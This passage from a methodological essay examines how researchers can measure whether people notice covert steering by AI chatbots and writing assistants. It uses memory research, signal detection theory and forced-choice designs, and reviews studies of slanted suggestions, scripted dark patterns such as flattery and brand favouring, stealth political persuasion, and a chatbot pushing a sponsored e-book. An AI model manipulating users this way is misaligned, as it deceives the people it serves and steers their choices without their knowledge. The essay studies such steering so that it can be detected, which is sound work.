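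Newell and Shanks find a similar mistake in experiments on unconscious learning. In one common design, people study strings of items that follow hidden rules, and later respond as if they knew the rules but can't state them. Many researchers concluded that the participants had learned the rules unconsciously. Other experiments suggested that participants were judging new strings by their similarity to whole strings they remembered, or by small rules of their own, so their failure to state the experimenters' rules was little evidence of unconscious learning. A company's instruction to its chatbot is like the experimenters' rules. A shopper may buy the promoted novel because the chatbot called it a prize-winner. Even if they can't say that the chatbot was instructed to favour one title, they may have noticed the phrase that persuaded them.

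### How far back the question should reach

Nisbett and Wilson claimed that people have little access to their own mental processes. In one of the experiments behind this claim, participants chose among four identical products, such as pairs of stockings, and tended to pick the one furthest to the right. They said they chose it for its quality and, when asked directly, denied that position had mattered. Many psychologists took this as a clear case of unnoticed influence.

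Newell and Shanks disagree. They suppose that people examined the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the last. Because the stockings were identical, this rule would lead people to choose the last pair. On this account, position determined only the order of the comparisons, so people who cited quality were correctly reporting the basis of their decision. Newell and Shanks compare them to a woman who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the one she saw on Thursday, since nobody would say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced her.

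Newell and Shanks's argument depends on a distinction between *proximal* causes, which are at work at the moment of choice, and *distal* causes, which came earlier. In another of their examples, a diner orders spinach because they believe it is healthy, having forgotten that their mother once told them it was a good source of iron. The belief is the proximal cause and what the mother said is the distal one. Newell and Shanks argue that a person who can report the belief isn't making an unconscious decision.

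By the same reasoning, a shopper who says "the other books sounded dull" knows why they bought the promoted one, and the chatbot's descriptions are only a distal cause. This is a good objection to calling the purchase an unconscious decision, but a much weaker objection to the claim that the shopper didn't notice the chatbot's steering. Someone testing for manipulation wants to know whether the shopper realised why the other books sounded dull, much as someone investigating a dishonest mother would want to know where the belief about spinach came from.

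Before writing the question, a researcher should decide whether to test awareness of the proximal cause of a choice or the distal one. "Why did you choose this book?" is about the proximal cause, and most people will answer with a feature of the book. To find out whether they noticed the distal cause, the researcher has to ask how they came to think the book had that feature.

### "Reasonable and balanced"

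Two studies of AI writing assistants show how much the results depend on the wording of the awareness question. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without help. Everyone else saw suggested continuations of their text from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Without telling the participants, the researchers had prompted the model to generate arguments either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

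In a later survey, 45% of the people whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant moved opinion by a similar amount in the other direction. Each shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Participants who had used an assistant also rated their agreement with two statements about it on a five-point scale. The researchers separately asked participants what they thought the study was for.

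| Item | What it concerns | Result | What else could explain the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The writing assistant's suggestions were reasonable and balanced" | Slant | 10% noticed an imbalance when the assistant shared their view, 30% when it opposed their view | Agreeing with the suggestions |
| "The writing assistant inspired or changed my thinking and argument" | Effect, on both opinions and text | 34% agreed when the assistant shared their view, about 20% when it did not | Borrowing a phrase without a change of mind |
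| The purpose of the study | The researchers' intent | About 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions | Guessing about the experiment without noticing anything in the suggestions |

Jakesch and colleagues conclude that participants were often unaware of the assistant's opinion and influence. The item about slant doesn't fully support this. The researchers had made the assistant one-sided for everyone, yet three times as many people noticed when it argued against their views. People may be worse at spotting a slant they agree with, or they may notice it and approve. Someone who thinks social media harms society could notice that every suggestion was about harm and still call the suggestions reasonable. Anyone who found them reasonable but unbalanced had no good way to answer.

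Some participants may also have been partly right. Independent raters judged that 86% of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions supported its assigned view, compared with only 62% of its suggestions for finishing a sentence the participant had begun. Participants who mostly started their own sentences would have seen a more mixed set of suggestions.

A better question would be how many of the suggestions had favoured social media. The software logged every suggestion, so the researchers could have marked the answers right or wrong, and would not have counted agreement with the assistant as failure to notice its slant. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study of conversations with chatbots, offers some support for asking specific questions. Participants correctly reported that the gap between their opinion and the chatbot's had narrowed, though they greatly underestimated by how much.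 They also rated the chatbot's sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with them, and those ratings did not differ between a standard chatbot and a personalised one. The paper counts more than half of participants as having reported sycophancy, but that includes people who chose the neutral midpoint.

A different problem with the writing experiment's item about effect is that it mentions the participant's "argument", which could mean the text of the post, while the survey measured opinions. People who shared the assistant's view accepted more of its suggestions and were more likely to say that it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, but they may have been describing help with the writing. Someone whose opinion had changed but who typed every word might have disagreed with the statement.

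The totals also don't show that people underreported the effect. Compared with the control group, 10 more people in every 100 who used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, so the assistant moved at least that many to say so. Across both versions of the assistant, between 20 and 34 in 100 said it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument. The assistant surely moved some people in ways that a three-option survey question didn't capture, but the majority who denied any effect could mostly have been right.

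### The 2026 experiments

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues published a larger follow-up, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, in *Science Advances*. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that it consisted of two experiments with 2,582 participants.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept them with the tab key. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then gave their opinion of testing, in a survey that included unrelated topics to disguise the study's purpose.

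People who received suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the unaided group, on a five-point scale from no to yes. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text. Those people had chosen to ignore the suggestions, so comparing them with the whole control group is less reliable than comparing the randomly assigned groups. Reading the fixed list had a weaker effect.

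The second experiment had 1,097 participants and used GPT-4. The researchers measured participants' opinions weeks in advance, then assigned each to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. For example, a participant who typed "In my view" might see a continuation saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Opinions again moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* (2026) quotes the senior researcher, Mor Naaman: "We told people before, and after, to be careful."

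According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026), about three quarters of the people who received AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", the same phrase as in the 2023 experiment. Here too, the answer could express agreement with the suggestions. It could even result from the persuasion, since people the assistant had persuaded would be more inclined to find its arguments reasonable.

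Dolan adds that most participants completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. They could be right even though opinions shifted by nearly half a point, because that shift is an average. If nobody moved away from the AI's position and everyone who moved did so by one point, slightly fewer than half of the participants moved. If some moved further, the number would be smaller. The researchers could use the second experiment's earlier measurements to check whether the people who denied the influence changed their opinions less.

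The fixed list also bears on relevance. Both it and the suggestions gave people one-sided arguments, so one-sidedness alone doesn't explain why the suggestions had more effect. Something about receiving arguments while writing must have added to the effect. Williams-Ceci mentions several possible explanations, including that people infer their opinions from what they have just written, or that the AI's points come to mind more easily. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with AI, found that suggestions anchored participants' thoughts and influenced which ideas felt natural to pursue next. Its evidence is not strictly causal, but it suggests that the critical feature is instead which ideas the suggestions brought to mind and when.

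If that is right, a question about balance misses much of the influence. A writer could judge the balance of the suggestions accurately, accept none of them and still spend the essay answering points that the AI had raised. To test whether writers notice this, a researcher could show them their finished essays, ask which points first appeared in a suggestion, and check their answers against the software's log.

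The warnings give another reason to distinguish the assistant's slant from its effect. Participants who were warned that the assistant was biased still changed their opinions, although they may not have recognised the bias in particular suggestions. The assistant's influence evidently didn't depend on hiding its bias from them.

### What people remember afterwards

In the 2023 experiment, participants answered questions about the assistant after the writing task and the opinion survey. The delay was short, but answers that rely on memory can quickly become inaccurate because people forget details and fill the gaps with plausible explanations.

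Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, recorded explanations that could be of this kind. They had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with the help of an AI agent. At four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The specialists followed the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards they remembered most of their decisions accurately. But when they had to justify those decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

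Some users may have accepted the agent's choice without much thought and adopted its reasons later. Others may have found the agent's argument convincing at the time, in which case it was their reason and the agent was only an indirect cause. Asking users to justify the choice can't separate the two groups, because both would repeat the argument without needing to say where it came from. Asking for reasons when users make each decision would help, as would asking who first proposed the option.

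Questions about whether a view has changed rely even more heavily on memory, because people have to compare what they think now with what they used to think. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026), which compared interactive and static persuasion, asked participants after the session whether an issue had become less important to them, more important or neither, and asked similar questions about their intentions and beliefs. No participant reported a decrease. The persuasion may never have backfired, but anyone who misremembered their starting point would have misreported the change.

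Wolfe and Williams measured how large such errors can be. They asked students whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child and selected those with firm views on either side. Seven to eleven weeks later, 128 of them read a one-sided text about the research, gave their current view, and tried to recall their original answer. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 117 students. In the scores below, 1 is the most extreme version of the student's original view and 5 means unsure.

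| Students who read a text against their view | Original belief | Belief after reading | Original belief as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Second experiment | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |

In the first experiment, these students had moved 1.79 points on average, but the views they remembered holding differed from their current ones by only 0.44 points, about a quarter of the actual change. The fraction was also about a quarter in the second experiment. Students who were better at recognising sentences from the text were no more accurate about their own earlier beliefs.

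Wolfe and Williams describe a similar result from a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman. High-school students discussed school busing with others who shared their opinion, while a confederate of the researchers argued the opposite side. The students' opinions moved towards the confederate's, and the opinions they remembered starting with were closer to their new opinions than to their original ones.

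Weeks of ordinary forgetting must have contributed to the errors about spanking, and someone who has just finished a chat may remember their earlier view better. But the 2023 writing experiment produced similar errors within a single session. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the writing task, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. Instead, they asked participants at the end what they had thought of social media before the task. The assistant's slant shifted these answers by 14% of a standard deviation. Random assignment had made the groups' earlier opinions alike on average, so the shift means that participants were misreporting opinions they had held only minutes earlier.

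This also affects the finding that 10% of people noticed the imbalance when the assistant's suggestions matched their view and 30% when they didn't. The researchers sorted participants into those two groups by their remembered opinions, so some people whom the assistant had persuaded will have counted as agreeing with it all along. These people would probably also call its suggestions balanced, which would make the gap between the groups look wider.

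In 1989, the psychologist Michael Ross proposed one explanation for such errors, which is that people reconstruct their earlier attitudes from their present ones. They start from what they think now, then consider whether they are likely to have changed their mind about it. If they assume that their opinions are stable, they conclude that they have always thought the same. A user who sincerely denies that a chatbot changed their view may be reasoning this way.

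Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded people's opinions weeks in advance, so that people were less likely to feel committed to them. With that record, a researcher can check each person's answer to "has your view changed?" but not their answer to "did the AI change your view?"

### Asking during the conversation

Asking users while they are still talking to the chatbot would give them much less time to forget. But the question may make them suspicious. A shopper who has to say after every reply whether the chatbot seems biased will soon start looking for bias, and may then buy a different book. Newell and Shanks therefore recommend immediate questions only if they don't affect the behaviour.

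Asking at the moment of choice can also give people extra clues. Schmidt and Biafora describe experiments in which viewers respond to a visible target and then name the hidden stimulus on the same trial. A viewer who has just pressed the wrong key can infer that the hidden stimulus probably conflicted with the visible one, and so identify it without having seen it. Similarly, a shopper who is surprised by their own enthusiasm for a book might correctly infer that the chatbot had pushed it, without having noticed the push while it was happening.

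In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) recorded awareness both during and after a conversation. They had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. Each person received 28 replies, ten of which the researchers had scripted to contain a *dark pattern* (a manipulative design). The patterns were flattering the user, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in a topic the user hadn't raised and encouraging something harmful. Participants could flag any reply they thought contained a dark pattern. After each scripted reply, they accepted or declined the chatbot's suggestion, or chose between two named options. At the end, they rated how present dark patterns had been, from 1 (very absent) to 7 (very present).

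The researchers compared a control group with four groups that each received a different kind of help. Two groups learned about dark patterns beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example. For the other two, when software detected a dark pattern, a cartoon dog barked, named the suspected type and asked the user to reconsider. One could dismiss the warning, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

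| Group (30 people each) | Scripted replies flagged | Followed the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Across all groups, 120 of the 150 participants flagged none of the scripted replies. In the later ratings, the group averages ran from 3.12 to 3.55, a little below the midpoint, and did not differ significantly. A rating near the middle could come from someone who had noticed a few dark patterns or from someone who had no idea. A flag is easier to interpret because it refers to a specific reply that the researcher can examine.

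The lack of flags is still weak evidence that people noticed nothing. Three of the five groups had no briefing on the five patterns before they started, so a participant might have found a compliment insincere without thinking to flag it. Some scripted replies also lacked the intended pattern. When two of the researchers checked a sample without seeing the script, each found a dark pattern in 88% of the scripted replies, and they agreed on only 78%.

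The experiment also had no group with an unsteered chatbot, so the rate at which people followed the steered chatbot's suggestions doesn't measure its influence. People accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with flattery, but they might have accepted just as many without it. So although they rarely flagged the flattery, this doesn't establish that it influenced them without their noticing. In the brand comparisons, people chose the favoured option only 29.3% of the time.

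The comparison between groups is sounder and shows that an interruption can change behaviour. People who received a warning they could dismiss followed the chatbot 18 points less often than the control group. In one task, the chatbot favoured a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than its neighbour. Half of the control group chose it, compared with 13% of those who received the dismissible warnings. Yet these warnings did not significantly increase flags or the later ratings.

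A warning that names a dark pattern is stronger than a neutral question about whether a reply seemed fair. The group that had to write a reply came closest to answering an awareness question during the chat, and it followed the chatbot 8.7 points less often than the control group. With 30 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from about zero to 18 points, so the true reduction could be negligible or as large as the other warning's. All five groups could see the flag button throughout, so the experiment could not show whether the button itself made people wary.

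A researcher could measure this directly by randomly assigning both the steering and the timing of the questions. Suppose again that 40 in 100 shoppers buy the promoted novel from a neutral chatbot and 60 in 100 buy it from a steered one, this time with no questions during the chat. If asking questions during the chat reduces purchases from the steered chatbot to 50 in 100 and leaves purchases from the neutral one at 40, the questions have halved the steering effect. An experiment would need about 3,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size.

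A cheaper study would measure the influence only in uninterrupted people and randomly assign some of them to answer awareness questions immediately after choosing. A separate group would answer during the conversation. The questions would probably make this group suspicious, leading them to report more steering than ordinary users notice, while forgetting would lead those asked after choosing to report less. If even the interrupted users rarely identified the steering, forgetting would be a poor explanation for the low reports from those asked afterward.

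## Separating noticing from willingness to report

Suppose two shoppers have the same faint impression that a chatbot kept returning to one novel. When a researcher asks whether the chatbot was biased, one says yes. The other doesn't like to accuse anyone on a hunch, and says no. The researcher will count only the first shopper as having noticed, even though both noticed the same amount.

*Signal detection theory* is a way to separate what people notice from how readily they report it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* describes it as a framework for decisions based on noisy evidence, such as whether a test result indicates disease or whether a defendant is guilty.

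### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Even an unsteered conversation gives a user some reason to suspect steering. An honest chatbot may be enthusiastic about one book, or dismiss another in a line because there is little to say about it. Steered conversations give more evidence on average, but some look innocent. The theory represents the amount of evidence people get from each kind of conversation as a bell curve. The curve for steered conversations is further to the right, but the two overlap.

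Each person also has a *criterion*, the amount of evidence they need before saying yes. A yes after a steered conversation is a *hit*, and a yes after an unsteered one is a *false alarm*. People who relax their criterion produce more of both, while people who get better at noticing steering can produce more hits without more false alarms.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to calculate the standard measures. With a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F,

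d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The criterion lies −z(F) above the middle of the unsteered curve and −z(H) above the middle of the steered one, so subtracting the second distance from the first gives the gap between the curves, called the *sensitivity*, d'. The *response criterion*, c, is how far the criterion lies above the point halfway between the curves. A neutral person has a c of 0, and a positive c indicates reluctance to say yes. Both formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide (the *equal-variance assumption*).

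A report rate is therefore uninformative without the rate in unsteered conversations. Suppose 20% of people say that a steered chatbot was biased:

| Said yes after a steered chat | Said yes after an unsteered chat | d' |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 1.21 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.44 |
| 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 20% | 30% | −0.32 |

In the first row, people are fairly good at telling the two kinds of chat apart. In the third row, they can't tell them apart at all, and in the last row, they accuse the honest chatbot more often than the other one.

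Many experiments don't measure how often people report influence when there is none. In the 2023 writing experiment, every assistant was one-sided, so we don't know how many people would have called a balanced assistant unbalanced. In the experiment with the cartoon watchdog, people who had learned about dark patterns flagged more of the scripted replies than the control group did. They may have become better at noticing dark patterns or just more willing to press the button. Knowing how often they flagged the other 18 replies would help distinguish between these explanations.

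People's criteria for reporting that they noticed something do shift in practice. In *Late Positivity Does Not Meet the Criteria*, a brain-imaging experiment, 24 people reported whether they had seen which way a pattern was oriented. They reported seeing it 77% of the time when the session called for a liberal criterion and 49% when it called for a conservative one. Something similar can happen with slanted text. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) found that visual cues could change how much biased wording readers marked and bring their marks closer to experts', but did not clearly make readers better at telling biased words from unbiased ones.

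The closest laboratory parallel to asking users whether they noticed a chatbot's influence may be *inattentional blindness*, in which people absorbed in a task miss something unexpected in plain view. Researchers usually show the unexpected object to everyone, then ask whether they noticed anything unusual. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* added trials with no unexpected object to measure the false-alarm rate. Sensitivity was high (d' = 1.81), but people were somewhat reluctant to say yes (c = 0.31). Those values imply that about 72% said yes when the object was there, and that about 82% would have said yes with a neutral criterion. As a group, even the people who said no answered questions about the object better than chance.

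### How much the e-book shoppers noticed

When Salvi and colleagues asked the e-book shoppers about bias, 10.7% of the chat placement arm said yes. If that is the false-alarm rate, z(F) is −1.24. In the persuasion arm, 22.3% said yes, so z(H) is −0.76. Sensitivity is then 1.24 − 0.76 = 0.48, and the criterion is half of 1.24 + 0.76, or 1.00. The published rates give these values for the three persuasion arms:

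| Arm | Said yes | d' (95% interval) | c | Would say yes with a neutral criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 22.3% | 0.48 (0.27 to 0.69) | 1.00 | 59% |
| Labelled | 39.9% | 0.99 (0.78 to 1.19) | 0.75 | 69% |
| Concealed | 14.6% | 0.19 (−0.03 to 0.41) | 1.15 | 54% |

The persuasion arm's report rate is low partly because shoppers were reluctant to say yes. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, 59% would have reported bias. So would 41% of the chat placement arm, which means the 59% doesn't measure how many shoppers noticed the steering. At a d' of 0.48, which is small, a typical persuasion chat gave more evidence of steering than about 68% of placement chats did.

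A sensible person could easily arrive at a c of 1.00, even though it looks like a stubborn refusal to suspect the chatbot. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the rule for the best criterion in a related task, catching errors in AI-assisted work. The best criterion depends on how common errors are and how good or bad each outcome is. If a false accusation is as bad as missing real steering, a shopper should say yes when steering is more likely than not, given everything they saw. Under the equal-variance assumption, evidence at the criterion is e^(c × d') times as likely under steering as without it, which here is e^0.48, or about 1.6. This criterion would therefore be best for someone who starts out thinking that 62% of such chatbots are fair.

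When evidence is weak, a small change in what people expect can greatly change what they report. Shoppers who thought 50% of chatbots were unsteered would report bias 59% of the time, and those who thought 62% were unsteered would report it 22% of the time, even though both groups noticed the same amount. Salvi and colleagues expect detection rates to rise as consumers learn about AI persuasion, but a survey could show such a rise even if nobody had become better at spotting it. *Represented but misread* (2026) found this kind of shift in language models judging whether texts were AI-written. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% made the models readier to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, they gave nearly the same answer to every text, whatever the stated share.

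### Why 0.48 could be wrong

Chat placement is not a clean example of an unsteered chat, because the chatbot showed the sponsored book first. Some of the people who reported bias there may have noticed. When asked which books the chatbot favoured, they scored 37.6% on average, and naming books at random would have scored about 20%. If about a fifth of them had really spotted the placement and the rest were guessing, the true false-alarm rate was about 8.4%, and d' for persuasion rises to about 0.6. (Only 43 people in that arm reported bias, so this is a rough correction.)

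The calculation also assumes that both groups used the same criterion. Shoppers who have just come to like a book may be less willing to call the advice biased. If persuasion made their criterion stricter by 0.3 standard deviations, the real gap between the curves is 0.78 rather than 0.48. A pushy chatbot might instead annoy people and make them more willing to call its advice biased, in which case 0.48 would be too high.

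This problem is worse in the labelled arm. The advance warning probably made participants more willing to say yes. No group received the warning and then used an unsteered chatbot, so nobody can tell how much of the apparent d' of 0.99 comes from noticing.

Even in the laboratory, d′ depends on how the researcher tests people. Vermeiren and Cleeremans (2012), in *The Validity of d′ Measures*, had 18 students identify the direction of the same briefly flashed arrows in three tests. Average d′ was 0.62 in the standard test, where a visible arrow followed the flashed one, and 2.04 when a shape with no direction followed it. Students in the standard test tended to report the visible arrow's direction by mistake. A shopper's satisfaction with a book could similarly interfere with their answer to a question about bias.

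The calculation also assumes that the steered and unsteered curves have equal variance, which can't be checked with only one pair of report rates. The chatbots chose their own tactics, so some persuasion chats were probably far more blatant than others, which would make the steered curve wider. If it were 25% wider than the unsteered curve, the same two rates would put the centers of the curves only 0.29 apart.

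Finally, each shopper answered the question once, so d' describes the group, not any individual. The report rate of 22.3% could mean that everyone noticed a little, or that 13% of shoppers noticed the steering plainly while the other 87% noticed nothing and said yes at the placement rate of 10.7%. The second explanation also fits the naming scores reasonably well. If those who noticed named only sponsored books and the others did as well as people in chat placement, the average score would be about 74%, which is within the 95% interval of 73% to 88% around the actual score of 80.1%.

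The naming question also helps with the concealed arm, where the difference in report rates could be chance. Detection accuracy, which scores a "no" answer as zero, was significantly higher in that arm than in chat placement (9.5% against 3.6%). Some shoppers noticed the concealed promotion, which the yes-or-no answers alone couldn't establish.

### What to do with "not sure"

Salvi and colleagues made everyone choose yes or no. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave participants a third option in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*. They put 786 people into online groups of three for a ten-minute text discussion, without telling them that some teammates were AI agents. Afterwards, each person labelled both teammates "Human", "AI" or "Not sure".

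People labeled 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human teammates as AI. That gives a d' of about 0.12, with an interval that just includes zero. The transcripts contained clues, because a statistical model could pick out the AI in 95% of the groups with exactly one AI teammate.

About 16% of the answers were "Not sure". Yan and colleagues write that they did not force these answers into either category, but their rates divide by all the teammates judged, so in effect they counted "Not sure" as "not AI". The published counts are detailed enough to try the alternatives:

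| Treatment of "Not sure" | Called AI teammates AI | Called human teammates AI | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as "not AI" | 31.7% | 27.6% | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Left out | 37.7% | 33.1% | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Counted as "AI" | 47.7% | 44.2% | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Sensitivity hardly changes, but the criterion goes from clearly conservative to almost neutral. An evaluator who offers "not sure" as an answer should therefore decide in advance how to count it, and be wary of conclusions about reluctance to report that depend on that choice.

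Yan and colleagues also calculated a separate d' for each participant, found that the values clustered around zero, and concluded that participants were uniformly poor at the task. But each person judged only two teammates, which is too few to distinguish skill from luck. For someone who judged one AI and one human, their formula can give only −1.35, 0 or 1.35. Recognising that a teammate is an AI is also different from noticing that it is steering the discussion.

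### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Researchers who use ratings instead of yes-or-no answers also need a baseline. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave registered voters in three American states a general-purpose chatbot to use in daily life. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks. A control group of 1,106 kept the ordinary chatbot. Another 1,422 got a "stealth" version, which argued briefly against their existing view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional payments to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The remaining 632 kept the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject during the final survey.

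Conversations rarely gave the chatbot a natural opening to mention basic income, so after five weeks only a third of the stealth group had seen it do so. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested economic topics to the platform for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen a mention, and 44% had received an argument for the side the researchers had assigned.

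In the final survey, people rated their agreement with statements that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and that it felt biased. The table gives the effects in standard deviations:

| | Stealth, eight weeks | Overt, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude change towards the side argued | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Rise in "trying to persuade" | 0.128 | 1.55 |
| Rise in "biased" | 0.120 | 1.28 |
| Baseline for the two ratings | Control group's ratings of the ordinary chatbot | Control group's ratings of a chat about autumn |

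On a simple measure of support for paying everyone $1,500 a month, the attitude effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 95% interval for the stealth effect on attitudes just reaches zero. The rises in the stealth group's ratings are only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.049 after correction for multiple tests), and Velez and colleagues treat these ratings as exploratory.

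The stealth group's ratings would be hard to interpret without the control group's. The consent form told all participants that they might encounter persuasive information, everyone saw the new economics features, and some people probably distrust any chatbot. All of this could make people suspect persuasion even when there was none. Subtracting the control group's ratings removes the suspicion that the groups share, just as d' accounts for false alarms.

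The standardised differences also resemble d', because they express the gap between two groups in units of the spread within one group. If the ratings followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen stealth user would give a higher "trying to persuade" rating than a randomly chosen control user about 54% of the time. For the overt conversation, the figure would be 86%. The stealth campaign therefore affected what people reported, but only slightly. Stealth users were also slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, although they trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages.

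The average rise in perceived persuasion understates the rise among people who had something to notice, because about 40% of the stealth group never saw a mention of basic income. Velez and colleagues corrected the attitude effect for this incomplete exposure. Among people who completed the final survey, assignment to the stealth group raised the share who received an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the attitude effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.07 standard deviations for those people. The same division turns the 0.128 rise in perceived persuasion into about 0.25, assuming the chatbot affected only the ratings of people who received such an argument. If any mention of basic income could raise suspicion, more people had something to notice, and the figure for each of them would be nearer 0.2.

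Even after the correction, the arguments were a small part of each person's experience, because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. A user who noticed it arguing once in eight weeks might reasonably disagree that the platform as a whole was trying to persuade them. The overt group, by contrast, rated a conversation that had just ended. So the gap between 0.128 and 1.55 does not show how much harder a covert argument is to notice than an open one. Researchers would need to ask about individual conversations to find that out.

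The baseline also makes it easy for the overt conversation to seem persuasive, because almost any political discussion will seem more persuasive than a chat about autumn, even if the chatbot is balanced. Velez and colleagues used a better comparison in an earlier test on the same platform, where one version of the chatbot argued that social media is good for mental health and the other gave both sides. Asking those two groups an awareness question would measure whether people noticed the slant, with the topic held constant.

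### Making people choose

A researcher can avoid most problems with response criteria by using a *forced choice*. Each person sees one steered and one unsteered reply, in random order, and must say which is steered. A shopper who is reluctant to accuse anyone can't answer "neither", so the choice depends on which reply gives more evidence of steering.

The expected score follows from the two curves. The person is right whenever the steered reply gives more evidence than the unsteered one. The difference between the two amounts has an average of d' and, because both vary independently, a standard deviation of √2. Therefore

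accuracy = Φ(d'/√2),

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. A d' of 0 gives 50%, which is guessing. A d' of 1 gives about 76%, the figure in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)*. The e-book estimate of 0.48 predicts 63%, and the concealed arm's 0.19 predicts 55%.

A forced choice would also test the doubtful assumptions behind those estimates. The score in the persuasion arm would be about 57% if 13% of shoppers saw the steering plainly and the rest had to guess, or if the steered curve were 25% wider than the other. A test with around 110 people would have an 80% chance of distinguishing a score of 63% from guessing, but distinguishing it from 57% would take many more people.

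People making a forced choice can still favour one position. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* distinguishes this *position bias* from the criterion bias that affects judgments of one item at a time. Suppose a person with a d' of 0.48 leans towards the first reply. They might be right 80% of the time when the steered reply is first and 44% when it is second. The average, 62%, is close to the unbiased score of 63%, but a researcher who always put the steered reply first would report 80%. Randomising the order prevents this error. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* explains that a preference for one position then doesn't push the results in a particular direction.

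Choosing the unsteered reply is harder. It should answer the same request, cover the same books in the same order, and be about the same length. The catalogue descriptions from the chat placement arm would be a poor match, because people could pick out the steered reply by recognising which one a chatbot had written. Jimenez and colleagues report that critics of a forced-choice method for studying confidence have raised the same problem, known as criterion content. A better match would be a reply from the same model, instructed to describe all five books fairly.

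But an honest chatbot may also favour one book, so a stricter test would pair a reply that favours the sponsored book with one that favours the book best suited to the shopper's request. Both replies would then be enthusiastic about one title, and the shopper would have to notice when the enthusiasm is misplaced. This is closer to what people would need to notice in a real shop, and those who do well on the first test could still fail it.

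Seeing two replies side by side also makes steering easier to spot than in ordinary use, because people can see when one reply leaves out a book that the other includes. A researcher could instead measure what people notice while shopping by giving each person two separate shopping sessions, one steered and one not, and asking only at the end which chatbot had been pushing a book. The answers would depend partly on memory, and the two sessions would need different books.

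Asking about bias after each session, like asking during a chat, could make people suspicious, and it might also distort their other answers. In *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience*, people reproduced how strong a visual stimulus had looked, and including a task in which they reported whether there had been a stimulus at all biased their reproductions.

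## What confidence ratings add

A shopper who picks the steered reply in 63 of 100 forced choices is evidently detecting some sign of the steering, but may not know it. One shopper with this score might feel fairly sure of many answers, while another believes every answer is a guess. A researcher can tell them apart by asking for a confidence rating after each choice.

The difference matters because people may not act on information they don't know they have. Dienes's *Subjective measures of unconscious knowledge* cites a 1992 review of experiments with briefly flashed stimuli. Participants based plans on stimuli they said they had seen, but not on those they said they had only guessed at. Similarly, a shopper who has a well-founded suspicion but believes it is only a guess would probably still buy the promoted book.

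### The guessing and zero-correlation criteria

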